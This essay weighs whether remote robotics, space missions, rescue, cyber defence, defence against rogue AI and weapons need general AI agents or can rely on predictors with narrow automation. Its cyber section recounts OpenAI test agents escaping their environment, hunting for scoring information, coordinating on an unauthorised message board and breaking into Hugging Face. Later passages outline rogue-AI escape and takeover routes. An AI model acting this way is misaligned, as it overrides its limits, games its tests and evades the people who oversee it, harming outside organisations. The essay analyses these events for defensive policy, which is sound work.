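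These ratios work only if the cars don't all need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. The company said afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the surge in requests created a backlog and waiting cars added to the congestion. If each of 3,000 cars needs one minute of help an hour, 50 people are busy on average. If a blackout raises this to six minutes, the company needs 300 people.

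A stopped car may be safe for its passengers but block a fire engine. Waymo said it would give its cars better information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. This is a change to driving software. More staff on call would also have helped, and neither fix requires a car that can do anything except drive.

Shop robots can have similar ratios of robots to workers. The news site Rest of World reported in 2025 that workers in Manila were supervising robots that restock drinks in Japanese convenience stores. Each worker watched about 50 robots and took control when one made a mistake, which happened about 4% of the time. A robot that drops a bottle can stop and wait without much harm.

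Homes are less predictable than shops. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried the household robot NEO in October 2025, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it during all the chores she saw. Using one operator per robot saves no labour, although the operator can be far away. The Mars rover Perseverance needs even more people, with a robotic operations team of up to 60 engineers, according to Maimone and colleagues.

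Care robots also need a better safe state than freezing in place. Freezing is harmless when a robot is carrying laundry, but it leaves a patient suspended if the robot is lifting her out of bed. The robot must be able to lower her gently without waiting for advice or relying on a connection. Engineers can design that response in advance, and where they haven't managed to, a nurse can do the lifting.

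### An outpost that has to repair itself

An unstaffed base on Mars that makes fuel and has to run for years is a better case for an agent. Dust could jam a pump while a valve leaks and a power cable fails. New parts couldn't arrive quickly, because good opportunities to launch to Mars come only about every 26 months. A robot might have to cut up one machine to mend another, and the repair could involve dozens of decisions that depend on what the robot finds inside.

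Most of these faults could still wait for people if engineers built the base with spare pumps, separate power supplies and a way to shut down each part without damaging the others. Replacing standard parts needs only narrow automation, so a robot could do it by itself. People could plan less routine repairs in daily batches with the predictor's help. The base would make less fuel in the meantime, so the designers would need to send equipment early and keep a reserve. Any astronauts living there could make the repairs themselves, with a copy of the predictor on site to avoid the delay.

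The hardest fault to handle would be one that nobody foresaw and that spread from machine to machine, ruining the base within hours. Narrow automation might not be enough. An agent able to deal with such a fault would need broad knowledge of engineering, though it could act only on the equipment at the base. If an empty base were lost, people could build another, though the loss would be expensive. It would be much worse to lose a base that a crew needed for the journey home, which is a good reason not to send the crew until the fuel is in the tanks.

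### Probes that get only one chance

A spacecraft flying past a planet can't stop and wait. In July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons was due to pass Pluto, its computer overloaded and the spacecraft went into a safe state. Signals took about four and a half hours each way. Engineers restored normal operations in three days, and the spacecraft then carried out the flyby using commands they had written long before. They could write the commands that early because planets move very predictably.

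A probe to the nearest star would be harder to help. It would be about 4.2 light-years away on arrival, so 20 exchanges with Earth would take about 170 years. The probe would have to detect faults, switch to spare parts and probably rewrite some of its own software. But its repair program would need to work on only one spacecraft, and engineers could test the program for years on an identical spacecraft before launch.

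Anthropic imagines probes that descend through the ice of moons such as Europa or Titan and find their own way through the oceans below. Such a probe would have to steer around unknown obstacles and choose what to examine. Narrow software already does a modest version of this choosing on Mars, where a program called AEGIS picks rocks for the rovers' lasers using criteria set by scientists. AEGIS might miss something that scientists hadn't thought to look for, and a general agent might notice it. That is a real advantage, but missing a discovery on one expedition isn't a serious enough loss to make general agents necessary.

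### Rescue without a radio link

Disaster work is the hardest of these cases because people may die while a robot waits for instructions. In October 2011, a robot called Quince was surveying a damaged reactor building at Fukushima when its communication cable failed, and its operators had to leave it there.

Search robots have become much better at working without a radio link. In the final of the Subterranean Challenge, which the American defence research agency DARPA held in 2021, teams of robots explored tunnels and caves and looked for objects such as backpacks and heated dummies. Each team had one human supervisor outside, and its robots often lost contact. The two best teams each found 23 of 40 objects in an hour. The robots explored by themselves, dropped radio relays along the way and came back into range to report, all of which is narrow automation.

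Freeing a person trapped in a collapsed building is harder than finding them. A robot might have to cut a cable, support a slab and stop the bleeding in a crushed leg. Nobody outside could plan the order of these steps or list every possible situation in advance, and no default action, such as stopping, would keep the victim safe. Usually rescuers can crawl in, lay a new communications cable or put a radio relay at the entrance. But if heat or radiation keeps them out and no signal gets through, a predictor outside can't help. A robot that could complete the rescue alone would need to handle rubble, tools and injured people about as well as a trained rescuer. It would be an agent with much broader abilities than a gate controller or a rover, but it would need them only inside the building and for a few hours.

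## Can cyber defence run by people keep up with autonomous attackers?

An intruder in a computer network can notice the defences and try another way in, and some attacks spread faster than people can respond. Defenders have four jobs: finding and fixing flaws before an attack, detecting an intrusion, isolating the affected machines, and dealing with an attacker who changes tactics. They may have months to find and fix flaws but only seconds to isolate machines, so whether people can keep up has to be judged separately for each job.

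### What AI attackers can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since beaten both trends. On every attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six of the test tasks that take an expert at least eight hours, so the tests can no longer measure its limit.

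AISI also has models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. However, the networks had no defenders, the models began with access to them, and they weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

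In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its AI model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so its operators had to check its results. Most of these details come from Anthropic alone, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little for them to verify its account.

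### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. Some of the test tasks were impossible. The agents escaped from the test environment and searched for answers and information about how the test was scored.

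Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another and about 700 joined the attack. The researchers didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the break-in, so the evidence on both comes mainly from the two companies.

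OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents went from a first foothold to administrator control of several of Hugging Face's server clusters in under 13 hours, though OpenAI reports such control over only one cluster. The Italian IT company noze summarises Hugging Face's own report in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. According to this summary, the agents gained administrator control at 22:43 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, more than 39 hours later, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access.

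Accounts differ on when Hugging Face detected the attack. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on Saturday. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". An AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion, and people then contained it. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

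OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June, OpenAI staff investigated an alert, traced it to a test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service for downloading software. Staff took the service offline, fixed the flaws they had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the night of 9 July, the agents had found another way onto the internet. The alert that led to containment came only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and OpenAI's responders began the shutdown the next day.

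People could have made the important decisions in time, because two weeks passed between the June alert and the break-in. Before restarting the tests, OpenAI's staff could have asked a trustworthy predictor how likely the agents were to get out again. A pre-authorised response could have halted any test in which an agent began probing the internal network. A group of security chiefs discusses this kind of authority in a paper on the attack. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the paper covers naming a human owner for each agent and approving in advance the power to shut it down.

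### Finding flaws and fixing them

An attack is easiest to defeat when it relies on a flaw that somebody has already fixed. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers, 90% of those vulnerable to it, within ten minutes. Nobody could have organised a response that quickly, but Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, and computers with the fix installed were safe however fast the worm spread.

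AI can now do much of the work of finding flaws and writing fixes. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' programs searched 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't known about. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a fix, and each task cost about $152. The programs had to work without human help, but they needed only the source code and a sealed computer to test it on, so a scaffold querying a predictor could do something similar.

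Since then, AI companies have given defenders early access to stronger models. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing together with Mythos Preview (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The project let large technology companies and maintainers of open-source software use the model before any general release. Anthropic said at the time that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, but that the maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them. Human experts checked each report before Anthropic sent it, to spare maintainers a flood of false ones.

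Organisations are also slow to install fixes that already exist. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* tracked flaws on a US government list of those under active attack. Organisations took about 55 days after fixes were released to install half of them, and 8% of the flaws were still open after a year. The median time before mass attacks began was five days. If writing a fix takes a week and installing it takes another 55 days, an AI that writes the fix instantly shortens the total by 11%. These figures predate Mythos Preview, and attackers using models like it will probably need less than five days.

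Most of the delay therefore now comes from checking reports, approving changes and installing fixes, rather than from finding flaws. Sometimes nobody knows where the vulnerable software is. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax told its staff to fix a known flaw within 48 hours, but they overlooked one system. Attackers entered through that system in May and stole data on about 147 million people.

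Some of the caution about updates is sensible. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and forcing hospitals to postpone operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. If it had first sent the update to 1% of those computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed.

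A predictor could help people decide whether to approve a fix by estimating how likely it is to break something and how likely attackers are to use the flaw before the fix is installed. FIRST, an association of security teams, already publishes a modest version of the second estimate, a daily probability for each known flaw that attackers will use it within the next 30 days. A hospital that can install only 100 fixes a month can use these probabilities to install the most urgent ones first. Owners of phones and browsers can agree to automatic updates in advance, and the software then installs them in stages without anyone approving each one. An agent might find every copy of a program and arrange each restart more cheaply than staff could, but the main benefit would be saved labour.

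Defenders will still miss some flaws, and an attacker may need only one. Drew Breunig concludes from AISI's results that hardening a system means spending more on finding its flaws than attackers will (quoted in Willison, 2026). Suppose a system has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 30% chance of finding each one. If the defenders fix 90, the attacker still has a 97% chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten. Fixing 99 lowers that chance to 30%.

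Several layers of defence make an attack less likely to succeed. An attacker with a 30% chance of getting through each of three independent layers has a 2.7% chance of getting through all of them. OpenAI recommends overlapping, independent controls of this kind, based on its own experience. Defenders also have the advantage of starting first and reading their own code, and one good fix protects everyone who installs it. They can do all this work slowly and carefully, which suits people working with a predictor.

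### Detecting an intrusion

Large networks produce far more alerts than people can read, so some automation is essential here. The difficult part is often to recognise that several minor alerts belong together. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an intruder is in the network on a given day, and that a certain type of alert is 20 times as likely if there is one. After $n$ independent alerts of this type, the odds of an intrusion are roughly

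$$\frac{20^n}{10{,}000}$$

One alert raises the probability to only about 0.2%, so staff would have good reason to ignore it. Four alerts raise it to 94%.

Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced alerts during the attack, but according to noze, the company didn't give them enough priority or connect them while the attack was happening. Hugging Face credits its AI system with flagging the intrusion by connecting the signals, so it seems to have done this late. Elastic, which sells security software, claims that its existing rules already cover the types of behaviour in the attack. That is easier to claim afterwards, and more alerts wouldn't have helped much if they had also gone unread.

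A trustworthy predictor would be well suited to combining alerts, because the task is to estimate a probability. It could run continuously and page someone when the estimate passed a threshold. It wouldn't need the ability to change anything on the network.

It could also help investigators work out what an intruder did. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which had failed. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face used AI programs to read the logs and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

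When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models for this work, they refused much of it because their guardrails couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. Guardrails could also block defenders' questions to a trustworthy predictor, even if its answers would be correct. Defenders would need to arrange access before an attack, perhaps by running a copy themselves.

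### Isolating the affected machines

After entering one machine, an intruder usually tries to reach others. CrowdStrike reported that criminal intruders took an average of 48 minutes to reach another machine in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest case in 2024 took 51 seconds. A person on call may be able to respond in half an hour, but can't read an alert, understand it and disconnect a server in 51 seconds.

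This function needs automation, but only simple automation. Security software can already disconnect a laptop from everything except the security team's own tools. Suppose that disconnecting a server costs $20,000 if there is no intruder and saves $2 million if there is one. Disconnecting it is then worthwhile once the probability of an intrusion passes about 1%, by the same calculation that set the threshold for the dam's gate. The threshold is low because staff can reconnect the server after a false alarm. A general agent would add little, since the right action is the same whatever the intruder wants.

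Isolating machines is more disruptive when people depend on them. In May 2021 an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States, found a ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. By 6:10 the company had shut down the entire pipeline to keep the attack from spreading to its control systems. The pipeline stayed shut for five days, and many filling stations ran out of fuel.

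Unlike a falling tree that trips a relay, an attacker could also learn the threshold and fake signs of an intrusion until the victim disconnects its own servers. Defenders can limit the damage by dividing the network into small sections and requiring a person's approval to disconnect the most important ones. They might also limit the automatic rule to disconnecting a few machines an hour, although a real intruder could then spread to the rest. A predictor could help them choose these limits by estimating how different attackers would respond.

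### When the attacker changes tactics

The case for defensive agents is strongest when an attacker is already inside and keeps finding new routes. Forlini quotes Hugging Face's investigators, who concluded that AI agents let an attacker test more paths and replace the failed ones faster. If an attacker opens a new route every ten minutes and the defenders need half an hour to close each one, then after eight hours the attacker has opened 48 routes and the defenders have closed 16. Good advice might halve the defenders' time per route, but they would still have closed only 32, while a defensive agent that needed five minutes per route could keep up.

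OpenAI expects criminals and spies to use groups of agents that work without human direction and share what they discover, and it calls for much wider use of AI in defence. Hugging Face also thinks defenders will need AI to keep pace. But neither company shows that the AI has to act by itself. Hugging Face's AI found and analysed the attack, while people contained it.

Defenders control the network, so they can close many routes at once. OpenAI's staff tried fixing particular flaws on 5 and 6 July, and within days the agents had found new ones. On 19 July another group of agents regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. On 20 July responders began taking broader measures that didn't depend on guessing the next route. They stopped the tests, blocked outgoing connections, removed the download service from the research environment and began rebuilding the compromised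 servers.

Defenders who rebuild also don't need to understand everything the intruder did. SANS recommends restoring machines from clean copies instead of reconstructing an attack path that an AI attacker may have partly made up. A company that has prepared the copies and practised the procedure can do this with people and ordinary scripts. Unlike most victims, OpenAI could switch off the attacking agents, because they were running on its own computers. Hugging Face couldn't do that, but it could cut the network connection and rebuild.

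Disconnecting some networks would cause serious harm. If an attack spreads through a hospital's systems within minutes, doctors may lose test results and patient monitors whether or not anyone disconnects the network. Spare equipment, paper records and separate networks would give the staff more time. If those weren't enough, the hospital would need a system that could choose among isolating machines, cancelling passwords and moving services to backups, and adjust as the attacker responded.

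Such a system would be an agent and would need to know a lot about software, but it could still be limited to a list of approved actions on one network. This limit matters more here than for the gate controller, because a computer command can do almost anything. An agent allowed to write its own commands and run them with administrator rights could copy itself, contact people outside or disable its supervision. An agent limited to actions such as "disconnect this server" and "restore this backup" could do much less, although even permission to cancel passwords could let it lock out the staff.

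### Harm from the defenders' own software

Defensive software has caused harm before. In August 2003, after a worm called Blaster had infected large numbers of Windows computers, somebody released another worm, Welchia, that entered computers without their owners' permission, removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Its traffic overwhelmed networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, and Air Canada had to delay flights. Welchia followed a fixed procedure, but an agent with the same purpose could choose its own methods, including some its author might never have considered.

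OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the company was testing them so that it could design safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) presents the incident as a sign that capable models can be dangerous even in tests for defensive or research purposes. OpenAI now recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to attack their production systems, because staff constantly change those systems and often introduce flaws by accident. This would find some flaws sooner than occasional inspections by people, but it would also put agents trained to break into systems close to an organisation's most important systems.

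It would be less risky to run the checks on an isolated copy of the system, with a predictor suggesting what to check after each change and people or fixed scripts applying the fixes. The copy may differ from the real system, so these checks would miss some flaws. The copy must also be isolated in practice, since OpenAI's test environment was supposed to be isolated too. In *Mythos or mirage*, a commentary for Airbus's security consultancy, Jowers (2026) warns that defensive agents bring significant operational liabilities. A company that gives an agent administrator rights has to secure the agent as well as the network, because an attacker who takes control of the agent gets those rights too.

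## Would defence against a rogue superintelligence or a hostile state require an agent?

A rogue AI is an agent that pursues its own goals, or a malicious user's, outside the control of the people responsible for it. It might copy itself to computers that its developers can't reach, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI could switch off. A superintelligent rogue AI would also be far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, so people might lose to it even with excellent advice.

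The argument for building a defending agent comes from the predictor's own advocates. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues ask why anyone would want a superintelligent agent before knowing whether a safe one is possible. Their answer is that humanity may need one to defend itself. Hostile actors could turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, or someone could exploit an uncontrolled superintelligence as a geopolitical threat, and treaties can make this less likely but can't rule it out. The argument takes up only a paragraph of the paper. Spelled out, it depends on four premises:

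1. Somebody will release a hostile superintelligent agent despite laws and treaties.
2. People with a predictor and narrow automation could not stop it.
3. Developers can make a defending agent that is safe.
4. Building the defender would not itself create the danger.

### Will somebody release one anyway?

Governments have a good chance of noticing a project to build a superintelligence. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Governments could license large data centres, inspect them and track chip sales. They could also give a predictor a country's power use and chip imports, and ask how likely it is that someone there is running a secret training project.

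Limits on computing power get weaker as methods improve, though. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 550 in five years, so inspectors would have to watch many ordinary companies and universities. A thief who copies a finished model doesn't need to train anything, and turning a stolen predictor into an agent takes little extra code. The people responsible for a rogue agent don't have to be hostile either, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test by accident.

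Small risks also add up over time. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody releases a rogue superintelligence, the chance over 30 years is about 45%. Limits and inspections that cut the yearly chance to 0.2% would reduce the 30-year chance to about 6%. So it is reasonable to expect laws to fail eventually, but how soon depends a great deal on how strict they are.

This need for an agent exists only if somebody else builds one. The need would then be real, but anyone can cite that possibility to justify building an agent first. Suppose two governments each think there is a 20% chance that the other is secretly building a superintelligent agent, and each starts a defensive project just in case. Once they discover each other's projects, both have a much better reason to continue, even though neither wanted an agent to begin with. A predictor that both governments trusted could help prevent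 this by giving each an honest estimate of what the other was doing, but only if both provided enough data.

### Could people stop it without an agent?

A rogue AI would need computers to run on, money, people or robots to do physical work, and some way of causing harm. Defenders can make each of these harder to get before any rogue AI exists.

Today's leading models need servers with hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory, so an escaped copy could run in a data centre but not on an ordinary laptop. Cloud companies could check who rents large numbers of chips and agree in advance to disconnect customers who show certain warning signs. Power stations and water companies could keep their control systems off the internet and practise operating manually.

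A rogue AI might try to release an engineered virus. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders, and cities can monitor sewage for unfamiliar viruses. Better ventilation, germicidal lamps and stockpiled respirators would slow the spread of almost any airborne virus. If each infected person would otherwise infect $R$ others, and these measures block a fraction $e$ of infections, an outbreak shrinks when

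$$R(1 - e) < 1$$

For a virus with $R = 3$, the measures have to block more than two-thirds of infections, and for one with $R = 10$, more than 90%. The people wearing the respirators don't have to be as clever as the virus's designer or know anything about the virus.

The predictor would help defenders find weak points. If its answers reflect as much knowledge as the attacker has, defenders can ask it which water system would be easiest to poison, then fix that one first. They would have years to do this, but the attacker might have only days between being discovered and being cut off.

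But as with software flaws, the attacker may need only one method that the defenders have missed. Failed attempts could expose the attacker, which favours the defenders, but a patient attacker might wait until it was ready to use several methods at once. A rogue AI could also get round many of the physical barriers by persuading officials to delay a shutdown or paying strangers to run errands.

Once such an attack began, narrow automation could disconnect networks and shut off power, as it can in an ordinary cyberattack. Coordinating the response would be much harder. Banks, hospitals, laboratories and power companies in dozens of countries might each see a small part of the attack, and the attacker could change its plan in seconds while their staff were still arranging a call. A general agent with knowledge of all these fields might coordinate the response better. Nobody has any evidence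 about how such a contest would go, so this premise is the hardest of the four to judge.

How much a defending agent would add also depends on what it is allowed to do. If it can act only on computers whose owners have agreed, people, a predictor and narrow automation could do much of the same work. It would add most if it had the powers that make a rogue AI dangerous, such as disabling a data centre in another country, or entering computers without their owners' consent and deleting copies of the rogue AI, as the Welchia worm did with the Blaster worm.

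### Could developers make the defender safe?

Bengio and colleagues don't claim to know whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible. They want the Scientist AI to help researchers find out, and to help determine whether any assurance of safety would be firm or only probabilistic. They think asking an untrusted agent for this help would be reckless, because it might propose code with back doors that people couldn't detect.

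Bengio was more confident in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks the mathematics behind the predictor's safety extends to an agent built from it. The agent would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He warned that if developers train an agent and its guardrail separately, a clever agent can find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Part of his solution is for the predictor to estimate how reliable its answer would be and reject questions it can't answer reliably.

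That solution suits a delivery robot better than a defender, because a delivery robot can wait when it meets something strange. A fight with a rogue superintelligence would consist largely of situations nobody had seen before, so a defender that rejected every doubtful action would often do nothing while its opponent carried on. Its developers could let it accept more doubtful actions, but that would remove much of the protection. The opponent would also search for situations that the defender misjudges.

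Still, researchers can study safe agents without releasing one. If people have a trustworthy predictor and strong preventive measures, they can postpone deciding whether to build a defensive agent until they know more about both the threat and such agents.

### Would building it create the danger?

A defender could itself escape control, a thief could copy it, or its owners could use it to seize power. Let $d$ be the chance that it causes a catastrophe in one of these ways. Let $r$ be the chance that a rogue superintelligence appears. It then causes a catastrophe with probability $f$ if people have no defending agent, or a smaller probability $f'$ if they have one. Building the defender lowers the total risk only if, roughly,

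$$r\,(f - f') > d$$

With $r$ at 10%, $f$ at 50% and $f'$ at 20%, the defender prevents three percentage points of risk. It is worth building if $d$ is 1% but not if $d$ is 5%. If limits on computing power cut $r$ to 2%, the defender prevents only 0.6 points, and even a 1% chance that it goes wrong is too high. So even imperfect prevention can remove the case for a defender. These figures are invented, but the same comparison applies to the real ones. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable to him. His own defender would have to meet that standard, including in the hands of whoever ends up controlling it.

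The inequality also leaves out one effect. A government that learns of a rival's defender may rush to build its own, which raises $r$.

To reduce these dangers, Bengio proposed in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2023) that several highly secure laboratories, overseen by many countries, research safe AI and defences against rogue AI. Multilateral oversight would make an arms race less likely, and having several laboratories would prevent any one of them from holding all the power.

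More laboratories also mean more chances of an accident. If each of five laboratories has an independent 1% chance of losing control of its defender, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one does. The other four defenders might contain the rogue one, but probably not if they all share the same flawed design. Much of the network's work wouldn't need an agent, though. The laboratories could start by using predictors to design vaccines, find software flaws and study how rogue AI might behave.

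### Guns that fire by themselves

States have to defend themselves against one another whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence, and they already use weapons that fire without waiting for a person. Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water only when it comes over the horizon, about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about 93 seconds, and one at 900 metres a second in about 31. The Phalanx hits targets only within about 1.5 kilometres, so it has about five seconds to shoot down the slower missile and less than two to shoot down the faster one.

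The crew decide when to switch the gun to automatic, and they can stop it. In automatic mode, it chooses which approaching objects to fire at by their speed and direction. This is narrow automation with human supervision. The gun has to be automatic because a person could not aim and fire in time, but it needs no knowledge of politics or military strategy.

Automated defences can also kill the wrong people. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet after the system classified it as an incoming missile. Both crew members died. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

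People make such mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The crew had several minutes to ask for an honest estimate of the chance that the aircraft was civilian, and that estimate might have saved the passengers. So even with missiles, the time available varies from seconds to minutes, and a machine has to make the decision only in the last few seconds.

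### Drones that lose their link

Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Each side jams the other's radio signals, so a pilot often loses contact with a drone just before it reaches its target. Some drones can finish the attack alone. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone's software keeps the vehicle in the centre of the camera image and steers towards it. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds.

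The pilot has still chosen the target, so this is close to a pre-authorised response. A drone that looks for its own target after losing its link is a different kind of weapon. The first version of the US rules on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, required designers to prevent this in drones meant to attack only targets chosen by people.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in 2025 that guidance over the last few hundred metres raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army then needs fewer than two drones for each hit, instead of five to ten. But both armies also keep a person in control by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam.

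An advantage is usually easy to tell from a need in civilian life, where a slower or more expensive method still does the job. But a slower army may lose a war, so one side's advantage can create a need for the other. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revised American manual on choosing targets makes this argument, suggesting that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. The manual expects people to move from starting actions to monitoring those that AI starts. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

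The manual's argument supports faster interceptors and drones that can finish an attack, but it gives much less support to a general agent that runs a campaign. Commanders seldom have to decide within seconds whether to attack a port or accept a ceasefire, and a predictor could help them compare the options much faster. If an enemy put a general agent in charge of its forces, and that agent fought better than people with good advice, the defending side would need one too. Like the need for a defender against rogue AI, this need would exist only because someone else had deployed an agent first.

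### Nuclear warning

A nuclear attack would leave leaders very little time to respond, yet several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine might take ten to fifteen minutes. After officers have checked the warning and reached the president, he might have less than ten minutes to decide. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control over nuclear decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither commitment is legally binding.

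Nuclear deterrence doesn't depend on a quick reply, so governments can take time to decide. An enemy that attacks first can't destroy submarines it can't find, and those submarines can retaliate hours or days later. The pressure to decide within minutes comes mostly from land-based missiles, which a country may lose if it doesn't launch them before the attack arrives. A government that relied less on those missiles would have more time to decide.

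A fast machine could also start a war by mistake. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system that never misses an attack gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days. When the alarm sounds, there is only about a 0.1% chance that the attack is real. If a second, independent system with the same error rate also sounds an alarm, the chance rises to 50%. A trustworthy predictor could report these numbers within seconds, giving a leader good reason to wait for better information.

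On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five, and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken reflected sunlight for launches. A predictor might also have judged the warning false, but a rule that triggered an automatic launch on satellite data alone would have sent Soviet missiles.

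### The rules at the end of 2026

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve every shot. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials, but the directive exempts supervised systems, such as the Phalanx, that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden attacks.

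In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive to account for AI's progress, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December. People also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials were working out the details in December.

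International talks have moved more slowly. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, met in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and that accord may not be binding. The result only partly supports Bengio's view that treaties will not remove the danger from hostile agents, because a self-steering drone is much easier to build and hide than a superintelligence.

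The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic's contract terms banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth demanded on 24 February 2026 that the company accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused two days later, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

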